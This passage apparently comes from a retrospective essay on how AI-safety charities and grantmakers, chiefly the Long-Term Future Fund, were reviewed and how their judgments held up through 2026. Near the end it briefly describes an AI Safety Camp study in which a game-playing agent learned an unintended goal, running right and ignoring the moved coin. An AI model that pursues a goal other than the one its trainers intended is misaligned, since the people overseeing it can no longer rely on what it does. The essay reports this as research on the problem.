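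Omega also suspected that personal ties had made Open Philanthropy too generous. One of its chief executives sat on Redwood's board, another board member was married to an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, and two of Redwood's leaders had current or past relationships with a grantmaker there. These ties justify closer scrutiny, but they don't show that the grants were affected.

### Redwood's reply, and the corrections

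Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, shared many of the concerns but disagreed with some. He thought nobody should be satisfied with Redwood's rate of output, and attributed much of the problem to its structure and management. He and his colleagues expected most of Redwood's value to come from futures in which it produced more per dollar than it had so far. A commenter pointed out that he hadn't answered the criticisms about senior staff, communication with other researchers or conflicts of interest.

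Omega based its claims about Redwood's working culture on private conversations, so readers could not check them. It reported hearing that Redwood had dismissed people after personal troubles made them temporarily less productive. One commenter said they had worked there and had an awful experience for such reasons. Beth Barnes, whose evaluations team used the Constellation office, wrote that she had felt very comfortable there. Both accounts can be accurate, because Barnes was describing the office, not employment at Redwood.

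Larks objected to a claim that people at Constellation felt pressure to act in a certain way. He argued that every organization expects this of its members, for example by asking them to wipe down exercise machines. Omega rewrote the passage to describe pressure to agree with senior people, such as in lunchtime conversations.

Omega made several other changes to the post during its first week. It clarified that only about $14 million had paid for Redwood's own work. The post had called Redwood better funded than any other nonprofit lab Open Philanthropy supported, but a reader pointed to the $30 million for OpenAI. The Omega member who replied hadn't known that OpenAI was once a research nonprofit. Omega also removed an allegation about unwanted flirting because the incident had not happened at Constellation.

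Comments therefore improved the public record considerably. They could correct dates, amounts and comparisons much more easily than claims from unnamed sources.

### Conjecture and the price of anonymity

Omega's second critique, also in 2023, was of Conjecture, a London company founded to work on aligning language models. In 2022, Larsen and Lifland had put its staff at about 20. Omega thought Conjecture's research was poor for an organization with so much money and doubted that it should grow. In follow-up comments, Omega said one reason was the limited research record of the staff, including the leaders, and acknowledged that the post should have made this more explicit. Omega also wrote that the team had no senior technical expert.

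In its critique, Omega questioned the chief executive's character and how Conjecture had presented itself to investors. After a commenter said they had heard a different account from people at Conjecture, Omega explained that it meant the pitch had made Conjecture seem focused mainly on products, not that the company had hidden its interest in alignment. This is a much milder charge than concealment, and it depends on what a few people remember of private meetings.

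Anonymity mattered more here than it had for Redwood. One commenter accepted that Omega was acting in good faith but noted that its members couldn't use their reputations to support claims where the evidence was ambiguous. *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces*, a reply on the Forum, appealed to the right to face one's accuser. It argued that anonymous criticism was obviously open to abuse if unnamed people could suggest that an organization stop hiring and raising money until it had answered them. Omega had acknowledged that its members might gain from the critiques, but without names readers couldn't judge whether any of them worked for a rival.

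Signing criticism is also risky, because Open Philanthropy funded much of the field and a critic might need its money. In a discussion under *Omega's Shortform*, where Omega reflected on how the two critiques were received, Oliver Habryka strongly disagreed with both but wanted more people to examine organizations in the field, especially after FTX. He considered the evidence about character the most important part of the Conjecture post.

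### Mowshowitz's guides for donors

Zvi Mowshowitz resumed giving donation advice with *The Big Nonprofits Post* (2024), which drew on applications he had read as a Recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* combined his findings from two years of applications. He also included groups that hadn't applied. Reading the applications helped him cover many organizations, but he had little time for each, so he relied heavily on rules of thumb and told anyone planning a large donation to do their own research.

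Each entry gives the organization's focus and leaders, its need for money, and Mowshowitz's confidence in it. He bolds the names of the groups where he is most confident in a modest donation, if the reader shares the group's goals and worldview. Separating need from confidence is useful because an excellent group may already have enough money. Larks made a similar distinction when he calculated reserves.

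A confidence level of "high" is harder to test than Larsen's 70 percent because it has no date or result attached, and a donor who regrets following it may have had different goals. Mowshowitz also knows many of the people he writes about and runs one of the listed organizations, Balsa Research, though he discloses such ties.

The second edition updates some of the judgments in the first. In 2025 Mowshowitz was more confident in the AI Futures Project, where Lifland now works, than he had been a year earlier, because he had taken part in its war games and its scenario *AI 2027* had since reached the US vice president. A document's readership is only an early sign of influence, however, and he did not go through the whole 2024 list to see which ratings had held up. He also set a higher bar for inclusion in 2025 to control the length, so a group missing from the second edition wasn't necessarily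 demoted.

### LessWrong's yearly vote

Since the end of 2019, users of LessWrong, the forum Habryka runs, have reviewed each year's posts a year later. They nominate posts, write reviews and then vote. The delay, from about one year for a December post to almost two for a January post, gives readers time to find out whether they ever used an idea.

Voters have a limited number of points, and each extra vote for the same post uses more points than the last. Four votes use 10 points and nine use 45, so a voter with 500 points could give nine votes to each of 11 posts or one vote to each of 500. The system records how strongly people feel while discouraging them from spending all their points on a favourite.

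In the first review, *Embedded Agents*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI, ranked first among posts from 2018. It introduced the problem of how an AI system should reason about a world that it is part of. Most theories treat an agent more like a video game player, who is outside the game and can't be damaged by it. The vote took place about 15 months after the post, so unlike first-day upvotes, it showed that readers still valued the ideas. It didn't show that anyone had used them to build a safer system.

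Only 59 of about 430 eligible users voted in that first review, and those who vote on an alignment post are often people the forum has already persuaded. Voters also judge writing, so an organization that mainly trains researchers or advises governments would barely appear.

### The designs side by side

Few reviews both wait before judging work and advise donors. LessWrong's voters wait longest but don't recommend where to give, while Mowshowitz bases his advice to donors mostly on organizations' plans.

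| Review | Who judges | Access | Delay | Are past judgments revisited? | Do donors get a recommendation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larks, 2016–2021 | One independent reader | Papers, finances and replies from organizations | Up to a year | Occasionally, in a later review | Yes, usually through his own choices |
| Larsen and Lifland, 2022 | Two people with their own research views | Public writing and conversations | None, since they assessed current work | Only to correct errors | No |
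| Shallow reviews, from 2023 | A small team of non-specialists | Mostly public documents | Up to a year | Inactive agendas go in a graveyard, without grades | No, apart from a few suggestions in 2023 |
| Omega, 2023 | An anonymous group | Public records, private conversations and some unpublished research | About two years after Redwood's first grant | Edits after comments | No list, but views on who should get less |
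| Mowshowitz, from 2024 | One writer | Grant applications and personal knowledge | Little, since he mostly assesses plans | Some entries, without a count of hits and misses | Yes |
| LessWrong vote, from 2019 | The site's established users | The posts and other users' reviews | One to two years | Yes, since each vote reconsiders how readers first received a post | No |

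## The Long-Term Future Fund from 2021 to its closure in 2026

Donors can give to a fund and let its managers choose which organizations to support. In 2021, Larks asked organizations which other group they most wanted to see funded, and they most often named the Long-Term Future Fund. The fund's 2019 write-ups had shown donors how its managers thought. Over the next few years, the fund made many more grants and explained a smaller share of them.

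### More grants, fewer reasons

Asya Bergal, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, became the fund's chair in February 2021. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported on the second half of that year, when the fund paid $2.08 million to 34 grantees. Bergal said the write-ups were shorter than before because the managers had more grants to assess and little time. She expected future reports to describe most grants in one sentence and to say more about large or especially interesting ones. Habryka had also blamed a lack of time for the short write-ups of November 2019, but he had planned to publish fuller reasons a few weeks later.

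At the end of 2021 the fund received two large grants from institutional funders, and Bergal guessed that small donors could no longer give enough to support its work. A large funder can ask the managers about a grant directly, so it depends less on public write-ups than a small donor does.

The amount of detail still varied by manager. Bergal handled nine of the grants. She explained two at length and a third in one sentence. She listed only the recipient, amount and purpose for the other six, all under $23,000. Adam Gleave gave reasons for all seven of his, including one of $4,800.

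Bergal also picked out three grants that had looked most exciting to her "ex ante": $50,000 for the alignment researcher John Wentworth, $60,000 for a period of independent study by Peter Hartree, who had worked at a careers charity, and $18,000 for a writer connecting longtermists with people who study how progress happens. The fund passed the first two to a private funder because it was hard to show that such open-ended work fell within what a charity may support. Most of the money for these highlights therefore didn't come from the fund, though its managers deserve credit for finding the projects.

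Some of the longer entries include concerns that a later reviewer could check. Evan Hubinger supported $305,000 for PIBBSS, a summer fellowship that pairs people from other disciplines with AI safety mentors. He liked the mentors but worried that the fellows would leave the field afterwards. He wanted to fund the program partly to find out whether they would, and a reviewer could now count how many stayed.

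Bergal's largest grant would be harder to score. A student in Belgium received $250,000 for a four-year biology degree at the University of California San Diego, with the aim of reducing biological risk. Bergal thought a good university raises a person's expected impact, and consulted a ranking that placed San Diego tenth in the world for biology. The student had said that without the grant he would work for a few years first or take out a large loan. So even if he becomes an excellent biosecurity researcher, the grant may only have helped him do so sooner or with less debt. Bergal also worried that paying for degrees would attract applicants who pretend to care about the cause.

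One grant in the report had already produced a result. The fund had given a New Zealand professor of public health $27,000 to find islands whose people could survive a catastrophe that blocked the sun, such as a nuclear winter. He found that some islands could probably feed themselves, but that a technological society might not flourish there if trade collapsed. The report could include these findings only because it came out so long after the grant.

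### Bergal's account of her time as chair

Bergal stepped down in August 2023 and wrote *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, which describes what went well and badly. The table gives her figures, and the shares and ratios are calculated from them.

| | 2020 | March 2022 to March 2023 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 211 | 878 | 4.2 times |
| Grants | 34 | 263 | 7.7 times |
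| Money granted | about $1.3 million | about $9.1 million | 7 times |
| Share of applications funded | 16% | 30% | |

She had pushed most for accepting applications at any time instead of in three rounds a year, an idea she credited to Ozzie Gooen. She thought this had considerably improved the fund's impact, because the fund reached projects that no other funder was set up to consider.

Bergal had no particular reason to think that the quality of the grants had declined. The table gives some reason to wonder, because the money grew faster than the applications, and the fund would have had to accept weaker projects unless the applicants improved. Open applications may well have attracted stronger projects, but Bergal did not compare results from before and after the change.

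Looking back, she thought that a number of the fund's grants had been great, and named seven that stood out:

- Manifold Markets, a site where people bet on future events
- AXRP, a podcast about research on existential risk from AI
- Robert Miles, the video maker
- the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked experts and skilled forecasters about threats to humanity
- David Krueger, an academic who works on AI safety
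- Vanessa Kosoy, who developed the infra-Bayesian theory that Larks had overlooked
- SERI MATS, the training programme now called MATS

These are judgments made in hindsight, and the list has what a hits-based funder would hope for, a few clear successes among hundreds of grants. But Bergal did not say what the fund's money had changed for any of the seven, and at least two had other support. Miles had income from his viewers, and MATS is also the success that Alexander Berger singled out for Open Philanthropy, so each of the two funders deserves only part of the credit for MATS.

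She devoted most of the post to the fund's faults, which led people who read a draft to think she had a low opinion of it. Her best guess was that its impact had been good overall. She thought it had become much less reliable, especially after FTX collapsed in November 2022 and applications rose while money became scarcer. From January 2022 to April 2023, the median applicant waited 29 days for an answer. The average wait over the fund's whole history was 54 days, a figure she called very unstable because a few people had waited a very long time.

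Bergal blamed the fund's structure and, in fair share, herself. The managers generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week alongside their main jobs, nobody formally managed them, and several had left. EA Funds had one full-time employee, Caleb Parikh. Bergal wrote that the fund had turned from a "lively epistemic forum" into a "solitary grantmaking machine". By default, one manager now assessed each application and Bergal checked the decision, whereas in April 2019 five managers had scored the applications and then argued about them.

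Five people working 3 to 10 hours a week for 50 weeks would have 750 to 2,500 hours in total, or roughly 50 minutes to 3 hours for each of 878 applications. Habryka had estimated in 2019 that vetting a stranger took at least five extra hours. This supports a former manager's comment on the post, which said that managers with so little time relied on their own networks and on other people's impressions. As a result, the former manager wrote, applicants they already knew were much more likely to get money. The former manager also thought it had been hard to make large grants to ambitious new organizations, which take longest to assess, and wanted full-time staff even if they had less expertise.

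Bergal wasn't convinced that the fund should lower its standard for managers. In her experience, weaker evaluators sometimes wanted to reject a grant she thought would be very good, or missed a reason why one would be bad. She often couldn't spot these cases from a summary, so she had to read the whole application herself, and she was already holding up the process.

She also explained that the detailed reports had stopped because the managers were overwhelmed. She had dropped the requirement for write-ups and moved the fund to a database of grants, hoping that managers would still publish their reasons. In hindsight, she thought it was obvious that they wouldn't without encouragement. She had also let grantees opt out of public reporting altogether, which she believed had brought in better projects.

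In her view, the fund had contributed less to public knowledge so that it could make more good grants. She stood by that choice but accepted that others might not. It was reasonable if the extra grants were good, but outsiders lost much of the evidence they would need to judge that. The fund gave out about a third of its lifetime total in the 16 months to April 2023.

### Grants at the threshold

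Bergal expected reports to become more frequent as the fund did more of its own fundraising, and several posts appeared in August 2023. A report on the grants since January 2022 came out on 2 August, and a public question session opened at the end of the month. In between, *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* appealed for money for the fund and its sibling, the EA Infrastructure Fund. Lawrence Chan, who had assessed a batch of AI safety applications, wrote there that he wanted to fund between a third and a half of them. The fund was on course to support a much smaller proportion.

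That month the fund also published its first post on its *marginal grants*, those at its threshold for acceptance, which it would make with its next dollar. A second post followed in November and a third in 2024. The third listed nine grants that the fund had narrowly accepted or rejected in the previous six months. The fund fictionalized them so that nobody could recognize the applicants.

The nine grants ranged from $6,000 to $175,000, with a median of $50,000, and seven concerned AI. The smallest would pay someone with a full-time industry job to spend weekends replacing parts of a language model with readable programs. The largest would fund three years of a doctorate on predicting how AI systems behave. Another would give a legal scholar $25,000 to finish a book on governing catastrophic risks, and another would give $50,000 to a community-building group in Southeast Asia.

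A donor needs this information because an average can mislead. Suppose ten projects cost $50,000 each and have expected values of 40, 20, 12, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. A fund with $300,000 supports the first six, for an average value of about 15, but the next $50,000 buys the seventh project, which is worth only 4. Larks never found a good way to estimate the value of an organization's marginal work from its average, whereas the threshold posts describe marginal projects directly. Whether a reader has good reason to give depends on how exciting they find the nine projects.

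The posts, however, describe applications at the time of decision and include nothing about results. The 2024 post also doesn't separate the projects the fund accepted from those it rejected. Because the applicants are fictionalized, readers can't later check whether, for example, a researcher built the proposed benchmark. Reported achievements, such as a group's growth from 20 members to more than 250, can't count as evidence either, because readers don't know which details the managers altered.

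The fund's managers could have learned a lot by comparing real applicants just above and just below the funding threshold. Such applicants are much alike, so later differences between them are mostly due to the money. If, two years later, 12 of 30 narrowly accepted applicants and 9 of 30 narrowly rejected ones were working in AI safety, the grants kept about three people in the field. Some rejected applicants would have found other funders, which an estimate of counterfactual impact should take into account. Thirty people in each group is too few, because a gap of three could easily be chance and rare large successes would hardly show up. By 2023, though, the fund had hundreds of applications a year to draw on. It would still have needed rejected applicants to answer its questions, which they had little reason to do.

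### What Giving What We Can checked

In 2023 Giving What We Can started evaluating the funds and charity evaluators whose advice it passed on to donors. Two of the six evaluations in its *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* concerned catastrophic risks. They covered the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund. Longview advised wealthy donors, but its fund took donations from anyone. According to Longview, the fund distributed $1.5 million from 2,171 donors through six grants in 2025.

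The researchers first asked each fund for information. They then identified the questions that would decide whether to rely on the fund, shared those questions with it, and investigated until they felt able to justify a decision. This took about ten researcher-days per organization, including planning and correspondence.

Townsend (2023) explains in *Evaluation report* that the researchers had first planned to ask whether a fund reliably supported the most cost-effective work. Outside reviewers objected that no evaluator could claim to meet that standard if it was taken literally. The researchers meant and applied a lower standard, roughly that none of the alternatives they had evaluated was clearly better ex ante. In catastrophic risk they had evaluated two, and they had not yet looked at a similar fund run by Founders Pledge.

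Both funds passed, and Giving What We Can decided to split the money in its own Risks and Resilience Fund equally between them.

| | Long-Term Future Fund | Emerging Challenges Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Usual recipients | Individuals, and small or new projects | Larger organizations |
| Share of grants related to AI | Higher | Lower |
| Time spent on each grant | Less | More |
| Would someone else have paid? | Less likely | More likely |
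| Strengths found | Good applicants, a good basic selection process, room for more money | Solid process, wide network of advisers, close contact with other funders |
| Faults found | Thin records of its reasoning, slow answers | Uneven depth of investigation, one-sided public reports |

The faults at the Long-Term Future Fund were the ones Bergal had described three months earlier, and the researchers also blamed a rise in applications that the managers couldn't keep up with. None of their reasons for recommending the fund concerned what its grants had achieved. In the same round they gave the same kind of approval to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, but they had checked the quality of GiveWell's cost-effectiveness calculations. Donors who saw the recommendations side by side could easily have assumed that they rested on equal evidence.

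The Longview evaluation came closer to assessing results. Townsend read nearly the full case for several of the fund's grants and only the donor version for the rest. He also saw some or all of the reasoning behind six other Longview grants or investigations, the internal guide to its process, and its annotated list of advisers. He came across only one project that Longview had considered thoroughly but not funded, so he could say little about what it turned down.

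For one older grant, made outside the fund, Longview had written down forecasts of what the grantee would achieve but hadn't fully checked them in its own follow-up. Townsend checked them using public information and found that the grantee had done at least as well as they implied. Most reviews of AI safety grants lack such a comparison, but this one covers a single grant to an organization Townsend already knew. Longview told him that it checks its forecasts only when it renews a grant. Like Habryka's plan to review grantees when they reapplied, this leaves out grantees who don't seek further funding.

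Giving What We Can was also evaluating a fund it had initiated in 2022. It had asked Longview to run the fund and had written the launch announcement and the grant reports, tasks it gave up partway through the evaluation. Giving What We Can, Longview, and EA Funds, which ran the other fund, were all projects of the same legal entity, Effective Ventures.

Townsend disclosed all this and criticized his own organization. For nearly every grant where he could read Longview's internal reasoning, that reasoning included the arguments against the grant, but Giving What We Can left these out of the public reports it wrote. He found that the Long-Term Future Fund told donors less but was more even-handed. He was less critical of the design of Longview's fund, which he credited with suiting a wide range of donors. Giving What We Can had given it that purpose, which was also the purpose of the Risks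 and Resilience Fund.

He also listed other limits, including a lack of time, limited expertise in catastrophic risk, and frequent disagreement among experts about whether a grant does good or harm. Because he couldn't publish the details of individual grants, readers had to trust his judgment about Longview, much as he trusted Longview's advisers.

### Why the managers closed the fund

EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund in August 2026, and on the same day the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund announced that they were closing it. Caleb Parikh, who had led the fund, explained why in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds* and noted that the other managers might not share all his reasons.

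Few others made grants in AI safety when the fund began in 2017. By 2026 several large programmes did, and Parikh expected billions of dollars more from employees of AI companies. He didn't think having more people read applications would be enough to spend that money well. He thought it was more important for the field to notice important ideas that others underrate and act on them quickly. He and the other managers also had other work that they thought was more valuable. Habryka, for instance, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform on which several funders choose grants together.

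Parikh's third reason was the legal and reputational risk that some grants created for the Centre for Effective Altruism. Many of the grants that excited him most carried this risk because they went to individuals or companies, or to work close to political advocacy, and he had found himself limiting what he would consider. He thought this trade-off was sensible for the centre but did not want to make it himself. In an undated notice in its *Evaluation Process Update*, EA Funds told applicants that, after a recent pause in grantmaking, the fund was prioritizing registered charities. Individuals had to wait longer, although the fund was known for making small grants to them.

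Parikh and the fund's successors disagree about who should choose grants. He argued that full-time grantmakers spend too little time doing research or running organizations to develop deep views of their own, so the fund relied on part-timers. Bergal had seen this make the fund slow and unreliable, and the former manager who answered her thought it kept the money within a social circle. EA Funds has now chosen a full-time team. The fund's published record doesn't show which approach works better, because nobody has compared the results of grants chosen by part-time specialists with those chosen by full-time staff.

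### The last $3.7 million

The managers decided to give about a quarter of the remaining balance, roughly $0.9 million, to the Transformative AI Fund as a seed grant. They kept control of the rest, about $2.8 million, for existing applicants and for Lightcone Commons. The announcement describes the plan for this money in two slightly different ways, once as going "primarily" through the first Commons round and once as going to existing applications and longtermist projects.

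Lightcone Commons uses the S-Process and expects to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round. When several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. If the Long-Term Future Fund put in $2.8 million and one other donor put in $8.4 million, and both wanted to fund a $100,000 project, the fund would pay $25,000 of it. Anyone who later evaluates what the fund's last grants achieved will therefore find that it paid for only part of some projects, such as a quarter of one and a tenth of another.

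Habryka is also on both sides of the arrangement, since he is a manager of the fund and started the platform that will distribute its money. Lightcone has waived its usual 5 percent fee, which would have been $140,000 on $2.8 million. A commenter approved of the waiver but said the larger problem was that, in so small a field, many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The commenter thought this acceptable as long as everyone recognized it.

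Longview Philanthropy is also closing the Emerging Challenges Fund, after one last round in late 2026. Small donors could read about that fund's AI grants, but Longview's other AI grantmaking is less public. Its *Frontier AI Fund* supported 18 organizations between December 2024 and September 2025, and Longview offers the report on those grants to people considering a donation of more than $100,000. Longview argues that private reports let such funds support riskier or confidential work.

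### Eight evaluators, one ready

The two closures left Giving What We Can without a fund it could recommend for reducing catastrophic risks. In 2026 it approached eight possible evaluators, but only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was available and ready. Giving What We Can hopes to have the result for that fund by December.

Donations that reached Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund before October 2026 still go to the two closing funds, each of which is making a final round of grants. Some of the later donations may go to the nuclear fund if it passes its evaluation, and the rest will stay unspent until a larger set of evaluations in early 2027. If no fund proves reliable in those evaluations, Giving What We Can's researchers expect to choose the recipients themselves, with advice from experts.

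The Transformative AI Fund has agreed to take part in 2027. Until then, Giving What We Can lists it as an option for donors but does not recommend it, because the 2023 findings were about how a different team chose projects for a fund with a broader scope.

Giving What We Can regards the seed grant as a positive sign, since the old managers could have spent that money themselves. The sign is modest, because the managers kept three quarters of the balance under their own control and Parikh is an adviser to the new fund.

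### What the new fund has promised

Lowe Lundin, who previously ran AI grantmaking at another foundation, leads the Transformative AI Fund full-time. Most of its grants will be below $150,000. EA Funds has promised to keep using the public grants database and to publish reports, quarterly at first, with totals by cause area and grant size, an assessment of impact, and write-ups of representative grants. Grants that need privacy will stay out of the database but count towards the totals. The new fund asks readers to judge it by these reports. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers did not have to explain their grants after Bergal stopped requiring write-ups.

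The fund expects to publish its first report before the end of 2026. None seems to have appeared by 7 October, eight weeks after the launch. EA Funds declined at the launch to give a target for how quickly applicants get answers but promised figures later, so the report should include them.

The first reports can contain little about results. A researcher who received a one-year grant in September 2026 would be three months into the work at the end of December, and about six months in when Giving What We Can plans to evaluate the fund. By then the managers can record what they expect each grantee to produce and by when, which the managers in 2019 seldom did.

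## What became of the organizations and people the early reviews judged

Anyone who starts from the famous successes and works backwards will conclude that the early reviewers had excellent judgment. A fairer test picks its cases from what the reviewers covered at the time, using rules that ignore how things turned out:

- research groups that Larks considered as places to donate in 2016 or 2017 and still covered in 2021, which are MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), CHAI, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), GCRI and AI Impacts
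- organizations that the Long-Term Future Fund's managers recommended at least twice between November 2018 and November 2019, which are MIRI, Ought, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), AI Safety Camp and the note-taking company Roam Research
- people whom those managers funded because of work on AI alignment they had already published, which are Robert Miles, Alex Turner and John Wentworth

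A judgment is *supported* if later events were more likely assuming it was right than assuming it was wrong, *contradicted* if the reverse is true, and *not testable* if events would have been much the same either way.

### MIRI leaves most of its research behind

In the 2017 review, Larks called MIRI a long-shot bet that was basically irreplaceable if its view of the problem was right. A year later the Long-Term Future Fund gave MIRI $40,000. According to the fund's *November 2018* (2018) report, the money was for research directions that MIRI had just made public, which the fund's managers considered one promising approach to alignment. MIRI declared these directions a disappointment in December 2020.

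Promising research often fails, so a failed programme is only mild evidence against the managers. Suppose half of promising programmes fail and 90 percent of unpromising ones do. Someone who initially gave a programme a 50 percent chance of being promising would still give it a 36 percent chance after it failed.

In the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2019 report, Habryka had also praised MIRI's staff, citing Edward Kmett, a core developer of the programming language Haskell, and programmers who had been early hires at good startups. Most of the engineers left when the programme ended. Their departure isn't evidence that he misjudged them, since very able programmers can spend two years on an idea that doesn't work.

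In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over research because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller calling for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. Larks had supported MIRI for its mathematics and thought that public outreach on AI policy was probably harmful, so donors who followed him in 2016 and 2017 helped sustain an organization that now mainly does what he warned against. The book's effect on the risk of catastrophe is as hard to observe as any paper's.

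The change of course tests Larks's other claim, that nobody else would do MIRI's research if MIRI stopped. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $593,000 for a research programme run by Sam Eisenstat, a former MIRI researcher, with half of the money going through MIRI. It also recommended $244,000 for a network of people working on agent foundations, MIRI's old subject, and $140,000 for the laboratory of Vanessa Kosoy, whose infra-Bayesian theory MIRI had once supported. So the research continues elsewhere with about $1 million from one donor, and much of the work depends on people who used to work with MIRI.

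This contradicts the claim that the organization was irreplaceable, at least in 2024. The claim may still have been true in 2017, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund didn't exist and a theorist who left MIRI would have had far fewer places to apply.

### Oxford closes the Future of Humanity Institute

By FHI's own account, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020, decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and closed the institute on 16 April 2024, after 19 years. The account attributes the closure to administrative friction with the faculty and doesn't mention the quality of the research.

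The closure therefore has almost no bearing on Larks's 2016 view that FHI's research was more likely to be useful than MIRI's. It is more relevant to what he reported in 2021, when the university had banned FHI from fundraising. FHI had told him that its money would last until fundraising resumed, which it expected in the new year, but the university didn't lift the ban then. Larks didn't know the reason for the ban, and noted that the silence made FHI very difficult to assess.

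Donors could have seen the risk of FHI's dependence on Oxford earlier. In August 2019 Habryka supported an extra grant for a doctoral student at FHI, partly because he believed that Oxford's budget rules kept FHI from paying such costs itself. He thought the Long-Term Future Fund should usually fill such gaps. In 2021 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) left FHI, partly to become more independent of the university, which is probably why it outlasted FHI. Nick Bostrom, FHI's director, now runs the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, which is listed among the small grants of 2025.

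Some of FHI's research can be judged by its later use. In 2021 Larks reviewed TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to catch language models repeating common human misconceptions. He wasn't surprised that more advanced models gave more false answers, since they learn to copy what people write. He didn't include it among the year's excellent papers. The FHI paper he did include proved limits on how much harm an AI system could do while learning to imitate a person. Within two years, OpenAI and Meta were reporting their models' scores on TruthfulQA, while the imitation paper has had no comparable use.

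Larks may still have ranked the two papers correctly. He judged them by how much they added to the understanding of very capable AI, and a company can adopt a test because it is convenient. But a reader who used his review to predict which of FHI's 2021 papers would still matter to AI companies in 2023 would have been wrong.

### CHAI and CSER

Larks thought CHAI was doing good work, but he left it out of his donation choices in 2017 because it did not want more money. He was right about the money, since in 2021 CHAI held about $11 million and spent $1.25 million. The pandemic had kept its spending well below plan.

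CHAI's research is harder to score. Critics such as Thomas Larsen doubted that its main idea would suit deep learning systems, and AI companies have not adopted it in the form Stuart Russell proposed. CHAI's influence may have come more from the people it trained. By 2021, Rohin Shah, who did his doctorate there, and colleagues at DeepMind were running the safety newsletter that Larks said he could not praise highly enough. Another graduate, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, started a laboratory at MIT. Larks credited CHAI with the papers its members wrote, but credited graduates' later work to the organizations they had moved to.

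In 2021, Larks agreed with Nuño Sempere that many CSER researchers weren't really focused on the long-run future. CSER's grants at the time were due to end by mid-2024, and it continued after that. Its survival doesn't settle the question, because a Cambridge centre can raise money for good work on other subjects. To judge whether Larks was right, a reviewer would have to read CSER's papers since 2021. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who headed CSER in 2021, was evaluating grant applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025. This shows that Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded CSER and chooses the candidates for the Fund's panels, trusts his judgment.

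### The two cheapest groups

In 2017 Larks thought GCRI's productivity was especially noteworthy because its budget was much smaller than MIRI's. GCRI has remained small. The Long-Term Future Fund turned it down in 2019, and it is not among the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations for 2025, though it may not have applied. This history doesn't show whether GCRI was good value for donors. Larks was counting papers per dollar, and nobody has checked whether GCRI's papers or its meetings with policymakers changed a decision.

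The outcome is clearer for AI Impacts, to which Larks gave a much smaller amount in 2017. By then it had surveyed 352 AI researchers on when they expected advanced AI and how dangerous it might be. It repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023, and 2,778 researchers answered the 2023 survey. Journalists and policy writers regularly cite the results. AI Impacts had only enough money for half a year of planned spending when Larks last checked, so he was right that it needed funding, and his donation was perhaps a good decision.

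### The Long-Term Future Fund's repeat grantees

In August 2018, the Long-Term Future Fund and another fund jointly granted $917,000 to five organizations, roughly in proportion to their staff numbers, with extra for MIRI (*July 2018*, 2018). The grants were meant to let employees pay for things that save them time, but the grantees could spend the money on something else, so there is no forecast to test.

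In November 2018 the new managers estimated that they could give about $800,000 a year to small projects and, assuming that 60 percent of the money went to established organizations, about $2 million a year in total. The fund paid out $1.76 million in 2019, close to the estimated total. MIRI, CFAR and Ought received $250,000, or 14 percent, and the other $1.5 million went to smaller or newer projects, nearly twice what the managers had expected.

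**Ought.** The managers gave Ought $10,000 in 2018 and $50,000 in 2019 because they liked its team and approach and wanted it to have more funders. In September 2023, Ought spun off its research assistant, Elicit, as a separate company, which raised $9 million from investors. The investment supports the managers' opinion of the team. It also gave the new company more funders, which the managers had wanted for Ought.

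It is still unclear whether Ought's work will help with AI alignment. Its founders hoped to show that AI could do large tasks by breaking them into small steps that people can check, and that this could work as well as training a model on whole tasks. AI companies have mostly trained their strongest models on whole tasks. Ought's method could still be safer, but that will matter little if nobody uses it to build the most capable systems.

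**CFAR.** Habryka supported CFAR in April 2019 while doubting that it could keep up its earlier impact. After the pandemic began in 2020, CFAR only occasionally held the introductory workshops that he valued most. The pandemic would have paused them anyway, but it doesn't explain why they stayed rare afterwards. His doubts look right. CFAR's grant was unusual in being both the fund's largest of 2019 and the one whose risks the fund had described best.

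Three months after Habryka ruled out making another grant to AI Safety Camp without much more investigation, the fund gave $29,000 for a fifth camp. This was its third grant to the organizers, who had by then received $95,000. Habryka (2019) reported that he had contacted more past participants and that their answers were quite positive overall. This small retrospective is one of the few follow-ups that a manager promised and then carried out.

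In April 2019 he wasn't sure he had seen any significant results from the camps. A later camp produced one, when its participants trained a game-playing agent on levels where a coin always lay at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the right. It could still play the game skilfully, but had learned a different goal from the one its trainers intended. The work grew into a conference paper in 2022, and researchers often use the example to explain why good behaviour in training can be misleading.

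Larks's estimate of the camp's reserves also held up quite well. In December 2021 he calculated that the camp had enough money for a year and a half if it grew as planned. In January 2024, about seven months after the money would have run out by that estimate, the organizers warned publicly that the next camp might be the last. They found enough money to continue, and in 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $200,000. The three people on the Freedom Track recommended all of it, while the six on the Main Track recommended nothing for the camp.

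The fund gave Roam Research $10,000 and then $20,000 in 2019, and Habryka wrote that the company should look for outside investors after that. Roam raised $9 million in 2020, so he was right that it could attract other money. The grants were meant to make AI safety researchers more productive, but nobody has measured whether the software did.

Metaculus received only one grant and so falls outside the rules, but it is included here because Habryka made a specific forecast about it. He expected the site to struggle unless somebody worked on it full-time. It later hired a chief executive and paid staff, and it grew. The main hope for the grant came true, but his warning was never tested because Metaculus didn't go long without someone working on it full-time.

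### Robert Miles, Alex Turner and John Wentworth

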